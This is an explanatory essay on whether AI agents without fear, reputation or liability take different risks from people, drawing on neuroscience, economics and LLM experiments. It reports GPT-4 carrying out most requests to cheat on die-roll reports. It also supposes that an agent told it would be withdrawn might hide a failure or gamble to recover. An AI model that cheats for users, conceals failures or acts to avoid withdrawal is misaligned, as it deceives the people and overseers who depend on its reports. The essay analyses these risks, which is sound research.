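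4. The feeling marks the option as bad or good. A bad marker works like an alarm, and she may drop the option before she has thought it through.
5. Slower, deliberate reasoning chooses among the options that remain.

In Damasio's account, deliberate reasoning by itself leans towards large and immediate rewards, and somatic markers counter this tendency. Leland and Grafman (2003), in *Experimental Tests of the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, infer that somebody who loses the markers should seek more risk.

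The hypothesis also connects two of the three restraints that agents supposedly lack, fear and the memory of past losses. The employee at the database remembers the last outage partly by feeling uneasy again, and that fear is how the memory changes her choice. An agent with an incident log has a record of the outage but no unease, and if Damasio is right about people, the record alone may not be enough to change the agent's choice.

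### Risk as feelings

Most theories of choice, including expected utility and prospect theory, describe decisions as calculations from values and probabilities. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue that this leaves out what people feel while they are deciding. They say a risky situation produces both a judgement and an emotional reaction, which often conflict. When they do, people often act on the emotion. For example, someone may believe that flying is the safest way to travel but still be too frightened to board a plane.

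Feeling an emotion while choosing is different from expecting to feel one later. *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* (Rick and Loewenstein, 2008) describes an investor who imagines how disappointed she would be if she bought a stock and it fell. When she makes the choice, that disappointment is only a thought about the future, and she will feel it only if the stock falls. Dan's embarrassment, in the comparison of four choosers, was also an expected emotion, which is why it could appear as a payoff of −10. The employee whose stomach tightens as she reaches for the keyboard has an immediate emotion. An agent could predict that a failed change will make people furious without having anything like that tight stomach.

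Damasio's theory suggests that a person without feelings will choose worse, because she has lost a useful signal. On Loewenstein's account, she will act more consistently on her own judgement, and her results will depend on how good that judgement is.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) tested the hypothesis with a card game now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The study compared healthy people with patients who had prefrontal damage and a history of poor decisions. Each player starts with $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from decks C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, which is much larger in A and B. Players don't know how large the penalties are, when they will come, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

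The experimenters stopped the game after 20 cards, and then every 10 cards, to ask players what they knew. They also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005), a later account of the experiment, reports that healthy players began to react in the five seconds before they chose from a risky deck. They also began to prefer the good decks before they could say which ones were good. On average, they voiced a hunch at about card 50 and understood the game at about card 80.

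The patients' skin reacted after they won or lost, but not before they chose, and they kept returning to the bad decks. Several of them worked out which decks were bad and still chose them. This may be the most worrying result for anyone judging an AI agent. An agent might explain clearly why an untested change is dangerous and then run it, and people could easily mistake the explanation for a tendency to avoid the danger.

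### The investment task

In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues looked for a situation in which the same deficit would help. They studied 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion. Eight had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes; four to the insular or somatosensory cortex, which handles signals from the body; and three to the amygdala, which is important for fear. All 15 had done badly on the Iowa task. The researchers compared them with 19 healthy people and 7 patients with brain damage elsewhere.

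Everyone received $20 of play money, which they could later exchange for a gift certificate. In each of 20 rounds, they could keep a dollar or invest it in a coin toss. They lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails.

Patients with brain damage that impaired their emotions invested in 83.7% of rounds, compared with 57.6% for healthy participants and 60.7% for the other patients. The largest difference came after losses. After losing a dollar, healthy participants invested in 40.5% of the next rounds, compared with 85.2% for the patients with impaired emotions. Healthy participants started close to the most profitable strategy and became more cautious as the game went on.

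The patients with emotional damage earned $25.70 on average, healthy participants $22.80 and the other patients $20.07. These earnings exaggerate the benefit of investing more, so the investment rates are better evidence. Each investment adds 25 cents on average, and the patients with emotional damage made about five more investments than healthy participants, so they should have earned about $1.30 more. They earned $2.90 more, and the rest of the difference was luck with the coin. Luck also explains why the other patients earned the least despite investing slightly more often than healthy participants.

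### Why the same deficit hurts and helps

The expected values explain most of the contrast. Ten cards from deck A or B pay $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties, an average loss of $25 per card. Ten cards from deck C or D pay $500 and cost $250, an average gain of $25 per card. A player who took all 100 cards from the bad decks would lose $2,500, more than the $2,000 they started with. In the investment task, an invested dollar is worth an average of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25, while a dollar kept is worth $1. Someone who invests every time has about a 13% chance of ending with less than the original $20.

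| | Iowa Gambling Task | Investment task |
|---|---|---|
| Option that could frighten a player | Decks A and B: −$25 per card | Investing: $1.25 per round |
| Alternative | Decks C and D: +$25 per card | Keeping the money: $1 per round |
| Does the player know the odds? | No | Yes |
| Does a loss reveal anything about the odds? | Yes | No |
| Patients with emotional damage | Keep choosing the bad decks | Invest more than healthy people |

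Fear keeps players away from a bad option in the Iowa task and a good one in the investment game. A $1,250 penalty in the Iowa task is evidence about the deck, so a player who becomes wary of that deck is learning from it. In the investment game, the result of one coin toss isn't evidence about the next, but the healthy participants who stopped investing after a loss reacted as though it were.

The Iowa result is weaker evidence about risk attitude than it appears, because the good decks pay more on average and also vary less. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* includes a card-by-card payoff table, in which a card from deck B has a standard deviation of $375 and one from deck D has a standard deviation of $75. Anyone who knew the payoffs and was risk averse, or even risk neutral, would choose the good decks. Patients who choose deck B are either strongly attracted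 to risk or failing to use what they have learned. Only an attraction to risk would be a difference in risk attitude, and an agent that maximised expected value would not share it.

Such an agent could still have trouble at the start. Deck B's first penalty comes on the ninth card. After eight cards, deck B has paid $800 and deck D has paid $400, so a player who judges the decks only by results so far has good reason to prefer deck B until that penalty.

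The database can present the same problem. Suppose that an untested change saves $1,000 when it works, costs $150,000 when it fails and has a 1% chance of failing. On average it loses $510 (0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $150,000 = −$510). Yet the chance that fifty such changes will all work is about 60%. After such a run, an agent that learned only from its own record would probably conclude that testing was a waste of time. The employee might have read about a company that lost its records this way and be frightened enough to test anyway.

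Volz and Hertwig (2016) similarly conclude that how reasonable an emotion's influence is depends on how well it fits the environment. Loewenstein made a more practical version of this point when discussing the investment study in Discover's *Do Emotions Cloud Common Sense?*. He said that the stock market pays people for taking risks, but that elsewhere people can lose their jobs and families by taking risks.

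### Loss aversion and the amygdala

Both tasks mix several possible differences. In 2010, Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs tried to isolate one of them, aversion to financial losses, by measuring it in two people with rare damage confined to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion* (Canessa and Motterlini, 2013) reports that the damage eliminated loss aversion. λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains in prospect theory, fell to about 1.

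Changing λ alone can reverse the decision to invest. Compared with keeping the dollar, investing either gains $1.50 or loses $1. If we ignore curvature and probability weighting, the bet is worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × λ, which is positive only when λ is below 1.5. A person with the classic estimate of 2.25 declines, and a person without loss aversion (λ = 1) accepts. A fixed λ doesn't explain everything that Shiv and colleagues found, because it would make healthy participants equally reluctant in every round, but they became more reluctant over time, especially after losing.

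Two patients are a very small sample, and the studies of healthy brains disagree. Canessa and Motterlini describe a 2007 imaging study that found no involvement of the amygdala in loss aversion. They also describe a 2013 study in which strategies for regulating emotions reduced both people's loss aversion and the amygdala's response to losses. The second result doesn't depend on brain damage, and it suggests that emotion contributes to loss aversion in ordinary people, even if the amygdala's exact role is unclear.

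People can also lose their loss aversion but keep other biases. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, tested two patients whose amygdalas had completely degenerated from a congenital disease. The patients gambled more than controls, but describing a choice in terms of losses instead of gains still affected them as it affects other people. An agent without fear could likewise take more risks than people and still change its answer when the wording changes.

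### Fear and anger

An agent without feelings would lack other emotions as well as fear. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that frightened people judged risks to be higher and made more cautious choices, while angry people judged risks to be lower and made bolder choices. Although fear and anger are both unpleasant, angry people's risk estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened people. These results held both for emotions people already had and for emotions the experimenters induced.

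Their explanation is that fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (ScienceNOW, 2003) reported the same contrast outside the laboratory, in reactions to the attacks of 11 September 2001. People who were mainly angry generally thought further attacks were less likely than people who were mainly afraid did.

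Removing emotion therefore has no single predicted effect. The database change, for example, loses $510 on average. An employee who is furious with her manager for demanding it might put the chance of failure at 0.5% instead of 1%, calculate an average gain of $245, and run it. A frightened employee who puts the chance at 2% expects to lose $2,020 and waits. A risk-neutral agent that has the odds right also waits, so it is more careful than the angry employee and makes the same decision as the frightened one.

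Fear changes what people believe about the odds as well as how they choose, so an agent that takes more risks than people might simply have more accurate estimates of the odds.

### What Iowa players know

The Iowa experiment became famous for the claim that players' bodies react to the bad decks before the players know which decks are bad. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. When asked "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", players may leave out what they are unsure about. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the original questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate its average result.

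When asked the better questions, most players correctly named the best decks each time, starting at card 20. They named the best decks more reliably than they chose them. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that would justify the choice. Maia and McClelland judged each deck by what the player had seen of it so far, because the $100 decks do look better early on.

They also offered other explanations for the rest of the evidence. The bad decks vary more than the good ones, so players' skin may have been responding to how much they could win or lose. In a modified game in which the good decks varied more, players' skin responded more strongly before they chose the good decks. The patients may find it hard to give up a choice that used to pay. When other researchers shuffled the cards so that the bad decks no longer started with a run of wins, patients with ventromedial damage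 did about as well as controls.

If this is right, we can learn little about fear from the Iowa patients. Failing to drop a habit that is no longer rewarded is a learning problem, and whether an agent has that problem need not depend on whether it feels anything.

In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues said that the hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, regardless of how much players consciously know. They pointed out that patients do leave a bad deck after losing, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. They also argued that dropping an old habit requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. This defense makes the hypothesis harder to apply to machines. A rule that blocks a tool for an hour after a serious error is also a stop signal, but nobody would call it an emotion. So even if people need a stop signal to play well,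 it doesn't follow that an agent needs a feeling.

The reply has a stronger point about the patients who could say which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Even if healthy players knew more, that doesn't explain why these patients chose badly. Maia and McClelland call this question fascinating and unresolved, and suggest that the damage may have cut a connection between what the patients knew and what they did.

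### Small samples and later tests

The samples are small because few people have the relevant kind of brain damage. An earlier skin conductance study from the Iowa laboratory compared seven patients with 12 controls. The investment result for amygdala damage comes from three patients. Two of them had also lost much of their ability to form new memories, although leaving them out didn't change the overall result.

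Later studies have challenged the skin-conductance evidence. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013), Fernie and Tunney recorded players' skin conductance during a computerised version of the game and questioned them every ten cards. Players learned to choose well, but their skin did not react differently before good and bad decks at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) reported several further tests, using a game whose odds changed over time, and none supported the hypothesis. The researchers did not conclude that the hypothesis was false, because a prediction can also fail when the measurements are flawed.

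A more direct test is to describe the gambles to patients and see which they choose. Leland and Grafman gave 17 patients with ventromedial damage and 27 healthy people a questionnaire that included nine pairs of lotteries. The two lotteries in each pair had the same expected value but different spreads, such as a 45% chance of $2,000 or a 90% chance of $1,000. If missing markers make people seek risk, the patients should have chosen the wider spread more often than healthy people. The patients chose it in a median of four pairs and the healthy people in a median of five, a difference that could be due to chance.

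The questionnaire may not have frightened anybody, though. One question offered an even chance of winning or losing $750, which most people refuse in other studies. Here 17 of 26 healthy people accepted, and so did 12 of 17 patients. If the imaginary loss didn't frighten healthy people, their answers couldn't show how the patients' lack of fear affects choices. Lottery questionnaires could be a poor way to compare agents with people for the same reason. An agent might match people's answers about imaginary money but differ from them when people have something real to lose.

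### How far the comparison with patients goes

Even perfect evidence about patients would not transfer directly to agents, because a patient's habits, memories and ways of weighing options formed while her brain still had the emotional signal it later lost. The rest of her brain may work badly without that signal, as seems to happen to patients who know which deck of cards is bad and choose it anyway. A language model never had such a signal, and training adjusted its weights to work without one, so there's no reason to expect the same gap between what it knows and what it chooses.

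This could make agents either safer or more dangerous than the patients. Training may have given them a substitute for fear, such as a habit of estimating the worst case before acting, or one of the emotion-like patterns that Anthropic found in Claude. But training only rewards what the developer measures, so if it never penalized rare disasters, the agents may have learned no substitute.

People who lost the system very early are a somewhat closer comparison. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Their basic cognitive abilities were normal, but both behaved very badly towards other people and were insensitive to the future consequences of their actions, much like patients injured as adults. The rest of the brain had not compensated as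 they grew up. Results from Talmi and colleagues' patients, whose condition was congenital, are more mixed. These patients gambled more but still showed the framing effect. One explanation Talmi and colleagues consider is that the disease doesn't show what the amygdala normally does.

A model learns differently from both groups. A child with early damage learns about danger mainly from what happens to her, and the damage may disrupt that kind of learning. A model learns from what people wrote, so it could in principle follow the conclusions they drew from their fear without having any fear itself.

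Patients and agents also differ in what motivates them to take risks. Shiv's patients wanted the gift certificate, so without fear holding them back, they took the bets that offered more money. An agent's motivation comes from its instructions and training, which may favour speed in one agent and refusal in another.

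## Predict the effect of missing reputation and liability

Neither economists nor psychologists find that having something to lose always makes people careful. Neurologists can study missing fear in stroke patients, but there are no comparable patients who lack a reputation. Economists have instead worked out what people should do when a choice could affect their careers or get them taken to court. Psychologists have varied who will judge a choice and observed how people respond.

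### One project, two choosers

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of gaining a firm 100 and a 40% chance of losing it 80. On average it is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 to the firm. The employee who decides whether to go ahead gets 5% of any gain as a bonus. If the project fails, she misses a promotion and has some awkward meetings, which together are as bad for her as losing 12. On average the project is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 12 = −1.8 to her, so she turns it down, although her firm would want it.

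An agent that gets the same share of the gains and loses nothing from failure expects 0.6 × 5 = 3 and accepts. In this case, the firm is better off with the agent.

If the firm's loss rises to 300, the project is worth −60. The agent still expects 3 and accepts, while the employee still expects −1.8 and declines. She is right this time, but partly by luck, because her payoff, like the agent's, doesn't depend on the size of the firm's loss. Removing her stake would correct her excess caution in the first case, but it would also lead her to accept a losing project in the second.

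| | Firm could lose 80 | Firm could lose 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the firm | +28 | −60 |
| Employee: 5% of gains, cost of 12 if it fails | −1.8, declines | −1.8, declines |
| Agent: 5% of gains, no cost if it fails | +3, accepts | +3, accepts |
| Chooser with 5% of gains and 5% of losses | +1.4, accepts | −3, declines |

Only the chooser in the last row makes the choice the firm would want on both projects. A fixed penalty for failure can't achieve this, because the employee accepts both projects if the penalty is below 7.5 and declines both if it is above 7.5.

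A language model has no use for a bonus, so the agent's 5% share is a simplified stand-in for whatever in its instructions or training pushes it towards gains. An agent whose goal was the firm's average profit, losses included, would make the choice shown in the last row, even though it has nothing of its own to lose. The argument from missing stakes is therefore strongest for agents whose goals count gains but not losses. It is easy to write such a goal by accident, as in "Close as many tickets as you can", which counts finished work but not deleted records.

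### Career concerns

The employee's cost of 12 needs an explanation, because firms could promise not to punish honest failures. The economist Bengt Holmström offers one in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). Employers don't know how talented a manager is, so they infer it from her results, and what she can earn later depends on what they infer.

A project with the same 60% chance of success illustrates his model. Employers think there is a 50% chance that the manager is talented. The project succeeds 80% of the time under a talented manager and 40% of the time under an untalented one. If it succeeds, the probability that she is talented rises to 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%. If it fails, the probability drops to 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. Weighted by the chances of success and failure, these two probabilities average 50%, the same as before the project.

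If her future pay is proportional to her perceived talent, the project is a fair gamble with her salary, so a risk-neutral manager has no objection to it. A manager who is even slightly risk averse would rather not invest, however much the firm stands to gain, because she doesn't take the firm's profit into account. Holmström adds that she will prefer projects whose failure people can blame on something else, since those reveal little about her.

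Even a risk-neutral manager can become too cautious when she alone can see how promising a project is. In Holmström's second example, a project's possible gain equals its possible loss, and the manager privately knows how likely it is to succeed if she is talented. The firm assumes that she invests only when the odds are favourable, so success raises its estimate of her talent from 50% to 60%, while failure lowers it to 33%. If her project has even odds, investing would leave the estimate at about 47% on average, so she does better by claiming that she found nothing worth doing. Once the firm expects her to be that selective, failure lowers its estimate further, and she becomes more selective still. The only stable result in the model is that nobody invests.

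An agent with no career has neither of these reasons to refuse. If those reasons are why the employee won't run the untested change, replacing her with an agent could be an improvement, provided the agent's goal accounts for the harm of losing records.

Reputation also affects people less as their record grows. Suppose employers start with as much information about someone as a single result would give them, and her ability never changes. The first result then gets half the weight in their revised opinion, and the tenth gets one eleventh. In Holmström's model, the effort people make to impress employers falls towards zero as their ability becomes known, but continues if ability keeps changing. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected errors in this part of the mathematics and left the results qualitatively the same.

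The same reasoning applies to a company that sells an agent. Thousands of copies can build a long record within weeks, after which one more ordinary failure will barely change customers' opinion of it. When the company releases a new version, customers have to learn how reliable that version is, so the company again has a reason to be careful.

### When reputation makes people gamble

The caution Holmström predicts in managers depends on their future pay rising in a straight line with their perceived talent. He points out that managers have less reason to avoid risk if a great reputation brings disproportionately large rewards, and that a manager whom the firm undervalues may take risks to prove herself.

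The threat of dismissal can have the same effect. Suppose a manager will lose her job, which is worth 50 to her, unless this year's profit reaches 100. A safe project would earn 10 for certain. A long shot would earn 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise lose 60, for an average loss to the firm of 28. She takes the long shot because its 20% chance of saving her job is worth 10 to her, and if it fails, she is no worse off than with the safe project, which guarantees her dismissal.

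An agent's choice here would depend on its goal. If it receives 5% of gains and losses, it expects 0.5 from the safe project and −1.4 from the long shot, so it chooses the safe project. If it receives 5% of gains but bears no losses, it expects 1 from the long shot and gambles as the manager does. An instruction to "reach 100 by December" could be the worst of the three, because an agent that cared only about the target would have the manager's payoffs without having her job. Companies that want to avoid desperate gambles should therefore check an agent's instructions for all-or-nothing targets, which can encourage such gambles even when the agent has no career at stake.

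### Following the crowd

Reputation can also lead people to copy each other. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may rationally mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own, although this is wasteful for society.

In the model from *Herd Behavior and Investment*, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Good forecasters receive useful signals about the investment and poor forecasters receive noise, but nobody knows who is which. Good forecasters tend to receive similar signals, so agreement looks like a sign of ability. If the first manager invests and the second has bad news, the second may still invest to protect her reputation. If the investment fails, she shares the blame with the first manager. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen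 found that, except in degenerate cases, the second manager has a reason to imitate the first even if good forecasters' signals aren't correlated.

An agent that doesn't care what employers think has no reputational reason to imitate others. It could still imitate them for information, because their earlier choices reveal something about what they knew.

Hansen and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve System, compared how often language models and finance professionals follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), they repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee gave matching instructions to four language models and averaged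 the results.

In the simpler version of the experiment, the models followed their private signals in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In a second version, the market maker who set prices did not know whether there was any news about the asset. There, the models followed their signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The models never ignored their own signals to buy or sell with the majority.

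The contrast is less clear than these averages suggest. The professionals herded in only about 5% of decisions in the first version and 6% in the second. Much of the remaining gap came from professionals who stayed out of the market whatever their signal. Hansen and Lee's slides from June 2026 show that the models also differed from one another. In the simpler version, Llama 3 followed both possible signals in 98% of decisions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so in 37% and 38%, less often than the professionals.

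The models' independence was not always wise. In the second version, the price did not yet fully reflect the information in earlier trades, so following the crowd could be the most profitable choice. In one round, the price was about 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored those trades and calculated that the asset was worth 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one. With the trades included, it was worth 96 on a good signal and 83 on a bad one, so a trader should have bought either way. When the experimenters added guidance on making optimal decisions, the models herded in 47% of decisions, each time when herding was optimal, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95.

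The experiment supports the claim that those models imitated less than professionals, but it doesn't show that missing reputation was the reason. No employer or client judged the traders' ability, so the professionals' reputations were not at stake either, although they may have brought habits from work. The models' failure to use the earlier trades explains their independence just as well. Swapping two labels so that red meant good news and green meant bad news also disrupted this independence, and the models followed their signals in only 51% of decisions.

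Less imitation might not make markets calmer. *Machine Spirits* (2026) placed 15 language models in simulated asset markets and found that their behaviour varied widely. Some agents raised volatility by successfully pursuing their own profit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress, which is when herding would do the most damage.

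### Answering to an audience

Career concerns involve money, but people also care about having to explain themselves. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how this affects judgement, focusing on when accountability weakens people's biases, has no effect or makes them worse.

Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

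Without these conditions, accountability can push people towards risk as easily as away from it. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested a model in which people who know their audience's views, and have no earlier position to defend, save effort by taking whatever position the audience will accept. If the employee at the database knows that her manager values speed, having to explain herself gives her a reason to run the untested change, whereas if she doesn't know her manager's views, she has more reason to look for flaws in her plan first.

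An agent that answered to nobody would lose both the conformity and the self-criticism. But people can describe an audience in an agent's instructions, for example by saying that a database engineer will review its reasoning. Although the agent cannot feel embarrassed, the instruction could still change its answer, because models learn from text in which explanations written for critical experts differ from other explanations. The instruction might also only lead the agent to justify the same choice more carefully, so a test would have to compare the agent's choices with and without it.

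### Responsibility for somebody else

People may be careful because their choice affects somebody else, even if they lose nothing themselves. In *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026) repeated Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson's 2009 experiment on this, with GPT-4o-mini in place of people.

Two players choose at the same time between a safe option, called Hare, and a risky one, called Stag. Hare always pays 8. Stag pays 9 if the other player also chooses it and 1 if not, so it pays more on average only if the other player chooses it more than seven times in eight. In one condition each player chooses only for herself, while in the other her choice also decides the payoff of a teammate who has no say.

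DeAngelo and colleagues report that in the original results, people took the risk about 61% of the time for themselves and about 44% of the time when a teammate depended on them. The model took it about as often as people for itself (61%), but its rate rose to 76% with a teammate, whereas people's fell.

Neither half of that result is very solid. When DeAngelo and colleagues renamed the options A and B, the model took the risk only 1% of the time for itself and 3% with a teammate. Its agreement with people evidently depended on the names Stag and Hare, which it had probably seen in many discussions of this famous game. Telling the model who it was could reverse the effect of responsibility:

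| What the prompt told the model | Risky choices for itself | Risky choices with a teammate |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 61% | 76% |
| No persona, options renamed A and B | 1% | 3% |
| "You are a man" | 79% | 56% |
| "You are a woman" | 63% | 18% |
| A 75-year-old | 74% | 43% |
| An introvert | 13% | 4% |
| A competitive person | 18% | 89% |

The model had no payoff in either condition, and the teammate existed only as a sentence in the prompt. The experiment therefore compares the model's responses to two descriptions of responsibility. This comparison is still useful because deployed agents also learn about their responsibilities from text, but it provides little evidence about how having a stake would affect behavior.

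Choices in the game also depend on both the player's attitude to risk and its beliefs about the other player. Against a program that chose Stag half the time, the model still chose Stag in more than a third of rounds, although Stag's average payoff was then only 5. Decisions within a session were also far from independent, because two copies of the model usually settled on the same option early and kept choosing it. The 15,000 decisions per condition therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent decisions would.

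Research on people is also mixed. DeAngelo and colleagues mention a 2012 study in which people took more risk for others than for themselves in some conditions, particularly when they were less accountable or more detached.

### Requests to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models that received the same kind of improper request. The project included 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, somebody sees a die roll in private and reports the number. They earn from 1 cent for reporting a one to 6 cents for reporting a six, so they can make more money by lying.

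In the most relevant study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for them. Another 975 people acted as human agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions. The first machine agent was GPT-4. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that people carried out 42% of requests to cheat as much as possible, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a second task, the agents reported earnings on which a 35% tax went to the Red Cross, and people carried out 26% of these requests and GPT-4 61%. Both nearly always complied with requests to be honest.

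Köbis and colleagues attribute the gap to moral cost, the discomfort of being dishonest, which human agents feel and models do not. This is plausible because the people who refused gave up a bonus and disappointed whoever had written their instructions, so neither money nor a wish to please explains their refusal. If so, this discomfort could restrain people even when nobody would ever find out, and the argument from missing stakes leaves it out.

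Cheating on request isn't the same as taking a risk, though. Developers train models to follow instructions, and that obedience could also make an agent careful. Compliance with requests to cheat fell most when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting the die to the user's instructions. Vaguer reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective. GPT-4 was easier to deter than the three newer models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results may not describe current agents.

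In the database example, this suggests that telling an agent to "never run an untested change on live data" will restrain it more than telling it to "act responsibly". An employee may need neither instruction. She might refuse an order to skip the test because she would think less of herself for obeying it.

### The judgment-proof problem

With a fixed penalty for failure, the employee made the same choice whether her firm could lose 80 or 300. Legal liability can do better because people have to pay more when they cause more harm, but they can't pay more than they have. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in the 1980s as the judgment-proof problem. Someone who cannot pay for the harm she might cause takes too little care and engages in too many dangerous activities.

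Suppose an hour of checking lowers a customer's chance of losing 300 from 10% to 5%, and the person checking would pay 2 to avoid the work. The check prevents an average loss of 15, so it is worthwhile. Someone who would have to pay the whole 300 will check, but someone who owns only 20 will not, because checking saves her an average of only 0.05 × 20 = 1. She would check only if she owned more than 40.

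An AI agent owns nothing, so checking saves it nothing, which makes it the extreme case of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. But a person with few assets skips the check because the work is unpleasant, and an agent has no such reason. It may check if its instructions or training favour checking, and skip the check if they favour speed.

The company that deploys the agent can be judgment-proof too. Suppose a start-up worth 100 considers the project with a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of causing its customers a loss of 300. The start-up can lose at most 100, so its expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 and it goes ahead, although the start-up and its customers together have an expected loss of 60. Making the company liable for its agent will not fix this unless the company has enough money or insurance to pay.

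### Substitutes for personal stakes

Only three things can change an agent's choice while it is making it: the model's weights, the text in its context, and the software and people that control its actions. Some people say agents do have stakes, because developers penalise them during training, withdraw them from service if they fail, and face lawsuits and bad publicity themselves. Each of these can affect the choice only through one of those three things.

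| Substitute | Whom it affects directly | How it can change a choice under way |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties in training | The model, before it starts work | Through habits already in the weights |
| Withdrawal from service | The developer, and users who must replace the agent | Only if the agent's context or training makes it respond to that prospect |
| The developer's liability and reputation | The developer's managers and staff | Through the training, instructions, permissions and approvals that they choose |

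Training penalties end before the agent makes its choice, but they leave it with a tendency to act in ways that avoided penalties before. That tendency can replace the consequences an employee faces for failure, and even improve on them, because a developer can make the penalty proportional to the loss, as in the last row of the first table. But the tendency may not extend to situations unlike those in training.

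Withdrawing an agent from service only superficially resembles dismissing a person, because nothing happens to the agent during its decision and its successor acts with different weights. Withdrawal can still make agents safer over time if developers keep the careful versions and drop the careless ones. But buyers can favor dishonest agents. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose agents based on their past reports of die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick fully dishonest machines than fully dishonest people.

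A developer could tell an agent that it will be withdrawn if it fails. An agent with a goal might then avoid failure so that it can keep pursuing the goal. But it might also hide a failure, or try a long shot to recover from one, as the manager facing dismissal did.

A developer concerned about its liability and reputation can limit an agent's risks before the agent starts work. It can train the agent differently, forbid certain actions or refuse it permission to delete records. Without that permission, the agent can't delete records, whatever its attitude to risk. But the people who give an agent its goal can become less careful because they are delegating. Köbis and colleagues found that about 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to write exact rules for a machine, and only about 15% when they could turn a dial between accuracy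 and profit, which let them have the machine cheat without spelling out how.

An approval step gives the decision to a person who has something to lose. If the agent at the database has to ask the employee before it changes live data, she may block the change because she fears a bad outage. But her other incentives also affect her decision. She may refuse a change that would help the company because she would get the blame if it failed, or approve a dangerous one because her manager wants it done today.

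## Check whether training passes on human attitudes to risk

An agent with nothing to lose could still be as careful as the employee at the database if training had given it her habits. A model can learn human attitudes to risk in several ways, but developers also train agents on scores for completed tasks, which can push them towards a different attitude.

### Routes from people to models

The most direct way training could pass on human attitudes to risk is through records of what people chose. Pretraining text includes trading forums, poker commentary and long posts about whether to leave a safe job for a start-up. To predict how these continue, a model has to learn which option people in those situations tend to take. The sample is skewed, though, because people write more often about a system change that deleted customer records than about the many changes that caused no problems.

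Stories and memoirs describe fear and regret, and what people did because of them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) that a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so representing the character's emotion probably helps a model predict what comes next.

Professional advice is a less obvious way for training to pass on human attitudes to risk, and an agent that learns from it may be more cautious than the people who wrote it. For example, the advice in engineering manuals is to test changes on a copy first, but even engineers who agree with it sometimes skip the test when they are busy.

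Raters add their preferences during post-training. A rater comparing answers about investing may prefer the one that recommends a diversified fund and ends with a warning. She has no money at stake, so her rating teaches the model which advice she prefers, which may differ from how she would invest her own savings.

A model may also make human-like choices without having inherited human attitudes to risk. Textbooks print famous questions about gambles together with the answers most people give, and the model may simply have learned those answers. GPT-4o-mini's pattern of choices between Stag and Hare collapsed when researchers renamed the options, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

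### What training on a score rewards

Agents also learn by trial and error. The developer has the model attempt tasks many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This favours the behaviour that earns the highest average score.

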